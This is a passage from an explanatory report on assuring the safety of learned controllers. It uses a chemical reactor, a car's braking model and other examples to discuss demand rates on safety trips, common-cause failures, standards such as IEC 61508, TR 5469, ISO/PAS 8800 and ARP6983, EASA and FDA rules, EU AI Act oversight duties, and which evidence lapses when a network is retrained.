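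If the learned controller runs the reactor closer to its limits, where it is most productive, and the trip therefore has to act once a year, the expected number of accidents rises to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year. That is ten times the old figure, although the trip itself has not changed. To get back to the old figure, the company could install a trip that fails only once in 1,000 demands, or move the planner's limit further from the trip point and give up some of the extra production. A safety calculation made for the old controller is therefore no longer valid for the new one.

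The multiplication is also inaccurate when demands are frequent. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, rates a safety function by failures per demand only if demands come no more than once a year. Above that, it uses dangerous failures per hour. If a trip's faults stay hidden until a yearly test, a trip that is out of order 1% of the time develops a fault about once in 50 years, and each fault lasts six months on average. With ten demands a year, a demand will usually occur before the next test finds the fault. The accident rate is then about 0.018 a year, close to the trip's fault rate of 0.02. The yearly test adds little protection in this case, though it provides most of the protection when demands are rare.

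#### Shared causes

All these products are valid only if the controller and the trip fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the demands under the old controller come from a temperature sensor that reads too low, and the trip uses the same sensor and so misses all of them. The expected number of accidents becomes 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01, or about 0.011 a year, eleven times the figure for independent failures. The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on such common cause failures to its hardware part, according to Genorma's standards catalogue entry *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

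Learned components can share causes of failure that don't appear on a wiring diagram. If engineers train a controller and its monitor on the same plant records, both may be wrong in the same rare situation, even if they run on separate computers with separate sensors. A monitor based on a simple physical limit is less likely to share the controller's mistakes.

The learned controller can also make the trip less effective by changing the reactor's state when the trip activates. Suppose the trip starts emergency cooling at 180 °C, and the cooling takes a minute to work. At the loads the trip was designed for, the temperature rises by another 10 °C during that minute, so the reactor peaks at 190 °C. If the learned controller runs the reactor at a higher load and the temperature rises by 25 °C instead, it reaches 205 °C even though the trip worked as designed. Engineers therefore have to check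 that the trip is still effective in the states the new controller will visit, as well as how often it will activate.

### Standards for industrial plants

TR 5469 provides a way to sort these cases. It first asks what the AI does:

- At level A, the AI is part of the safety system while it operates. A learned safe set inside a safety filter would belong here.
- At level B, engineers use AI only to develop the safety system.
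- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The example given is a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which describes the learned MPC on the reactor.
- At level D, the AI can't affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two.

It then sorts the technology into classes. Existing safety standards suffice for class I, but class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. For class III, no known set of methods yet reduces the risk enough. Deep networks are more likely to fall into class II or III.

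Plant owners could easily miss that a separate trip does not automatically put the controller at level D, where the existing concepts for risk reduction are enough. A controller that can raise the demand rate on the trip stays at level C and, if it is class II, needs an "appropriate set of requirements". Only level D allows the AI to keep learning in service, so no level allows a controller that updates its model while running and can also raise the demand rate.

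The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, advises against using AI for fault correction at the top three of its four safety levels. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, records that the software part of a new edition reached the formal approval stage in June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

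The new edition will cover some AI software. A draft scope from Britain's standards body, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, includes class I software, and class II software in combination with a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, safety levels apply only to the hardware that runs the software. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Process plants usually use the second arrangement. The examples meant to show engineers how to apply TS 22440 were still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, from Serbia's standards institute.

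IEC 61511 also covers trips and similar safety systems in process plants. The set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the main part from 2016 with its 2017 amendment, so a plant owner who installs a learned controller today has to argue for its safety using rules written before such controllers were common. This is workable if the network is outside the safety function, because the safety argument then relies on the trip.

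### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults in a car's electronics and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The car with the dry-road model falls under ISO 21448 because its brakes, computer and code all work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument about the AI system and covers its data and operation in service, but leaves manufacturers to justify how much error is acceptable.

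In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with known answers and don't change after training. That could include a prediction model fitted to flight data or an approximate MPC trained on an optimiser's answers, but not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, like those on the tokamaks and the distillation column.

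In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA is writing regulations for AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the November 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these general rules to each area of aviation. In June 2026, it published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent. Until the rules are final, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that the normal rules don't fit.

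The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and to show that the data represent those conditions and that performance holds in abnormal and extreme cases. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet these objectives. Developers can therefore choose a proof, a test or a safety filter, but they may not learn until late in a project whether the agency accepts their choice.

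The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in accepting planned changes. A medical device manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, an insulin pump manufacturer could retrain its dosing network on new patients' data if the plan covers this and the new network passes the plan's tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

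### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws (Annex I), or because it has a use listed in Annex III. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general.

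The EU has postponed these duties, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

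The same regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant only for performance optimisation or automation has none. The definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. A learned MPC that only saves steam would therefore seem to be a safety component only if its failure creates such a danger. If a separate trip reliably protects the reactor, the company can argue that a failure of the controller alone endangers nobody, but this would be hard to argue without the trip.

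The EU has moved the requirements for machinery into the sector's own law, and the European Commission must add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists human oversight and data governance among the requirements the new rules will reflect. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers in principle won't need separate assessments under the AI Act and the machinery rules. Aircraft and cars also come under their own laws, and EASA's proposal is meant to supply the aviation requirements.

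#### What the law expects of supervisors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware that people tend to trust automation too much. Companies that use the systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

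The Act sets no minimum warning time, so a fast controller could have a stop button that nobody can press in time, as the evidence on takeovers suggests. The word "effectively" gives an assessor grounds to reject such a design but doesn't specify how to test for the problem. EASA warns more directly that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations. A good answer would include measured response times from the plant's own operators. The draft of IEC 61508 is less helpful because, although it allows for a person to be part of a safety system, it doesn't cover human factors in detail.

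The table compares the main documents as they stand in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | What it permits | What it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current; next one expected in early 2027 | In draft: class I software, and class II with TS 22440 | Class III software; detailed human factors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 as guidance | Frozen class II networks, with additional requirements | Learning in service, except at level D |
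| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI in cars, with an assurance argument | How much error is acceptable |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 | Frozen networks trained by supervised learning | Reinforcement learning; learning in service |
| EASA's rules | First proposal published in 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Reinforcement learning for now; choice of methods |
| FDA change plans | In use | Retraining within an authorised plan | Changes outside the plan |
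| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk systems that meet the requirements | How to measure effective oversight |

### Which evidence lapses when the weights change?

Retraining the network changes the controller, even if its name and code stay the same, so any evidence about the old weights no longer applies. This includes the measured prediction error, the conformal calibration, and proofs about the network's outputs or reachable sets. Engineers have to repeat these tests and proofs, but they can sometimes reuse earlier work. For the certified approximate MPC described earlier, most of the effort went into computing the optimiser's solutions at 6.4 million states. Those solutions remain valid as long as the MPC itself doesn't change, so engineers only have to compare the new network with them and bound its Lipschitz constant again.

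When the network's weights change, evidence that never depended on them remains valid. This includes the bound on the nominal model in a two-model design, the proof of a safety filter and the failure rate of the trip's hardware. The demand rate does depend on the controller, so the company has to re-estimate both it and the expected number of accidents.

Replacing the network also restarts its operating record, which is a serious obstacle to frequent updates. A network replaced every month accumulates at most about 730 hours of operation. Even without a failure in that time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/730 per hour, or about 36 failures a year. The records of successive versions can reasonably be combined if engineers can show that the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most a small amount at every state the plant may reach. Similar average accuracy does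 not establish such a limit.

More data can make a network worse in the cases that matter most for safety. TR 5469 warns that as a model sees more of the common cases, it can become less accurate on rarer ones that still occur. Suppose engineers retrain the car's braking model after a dry summer. Its average error falls because nearly all recent stops were on dry roads, but its prediction for wet roads drifts from 5 towards 6 m/s². A test set drawn from the same summer would show only the improvement.

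A change plan for the reactor could guard against this. It might allow retraining once a month on the plant's own data, with the planner's limits and the network's size unchanged. The company would accept a new version only if its error stayed below 3 °C on tests that include start-ups and the hottest weeks. The new version would then run for a week without controlling the reactor, while engineers compared its proposed inputs with the old version's. This comparison would reveal large disagreements, but not how the plant would respond under the new version's control, so the company would also keep the old version ready to restore.

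Similarly, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a high-risk system that keeps learning in service changes in ways the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. Both this rule and the FDA's depend on the quality of the tests in the plan, and reusing the tests makes them less reliable. A version that exceeds the 3 °C limit in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. If engineers train 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one.

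Evidence can also become invalid while the network's weights stay the same. A new catalyst, a clogged heat exchanger or a different feed changes the plant that the model describes, and a network with fixed weights can't adapt. EASA therefore suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect such drift after approval. On the reactor, the monitor that switches to the old controller when the prediction error grows would also show the engineers when to retrain the network.
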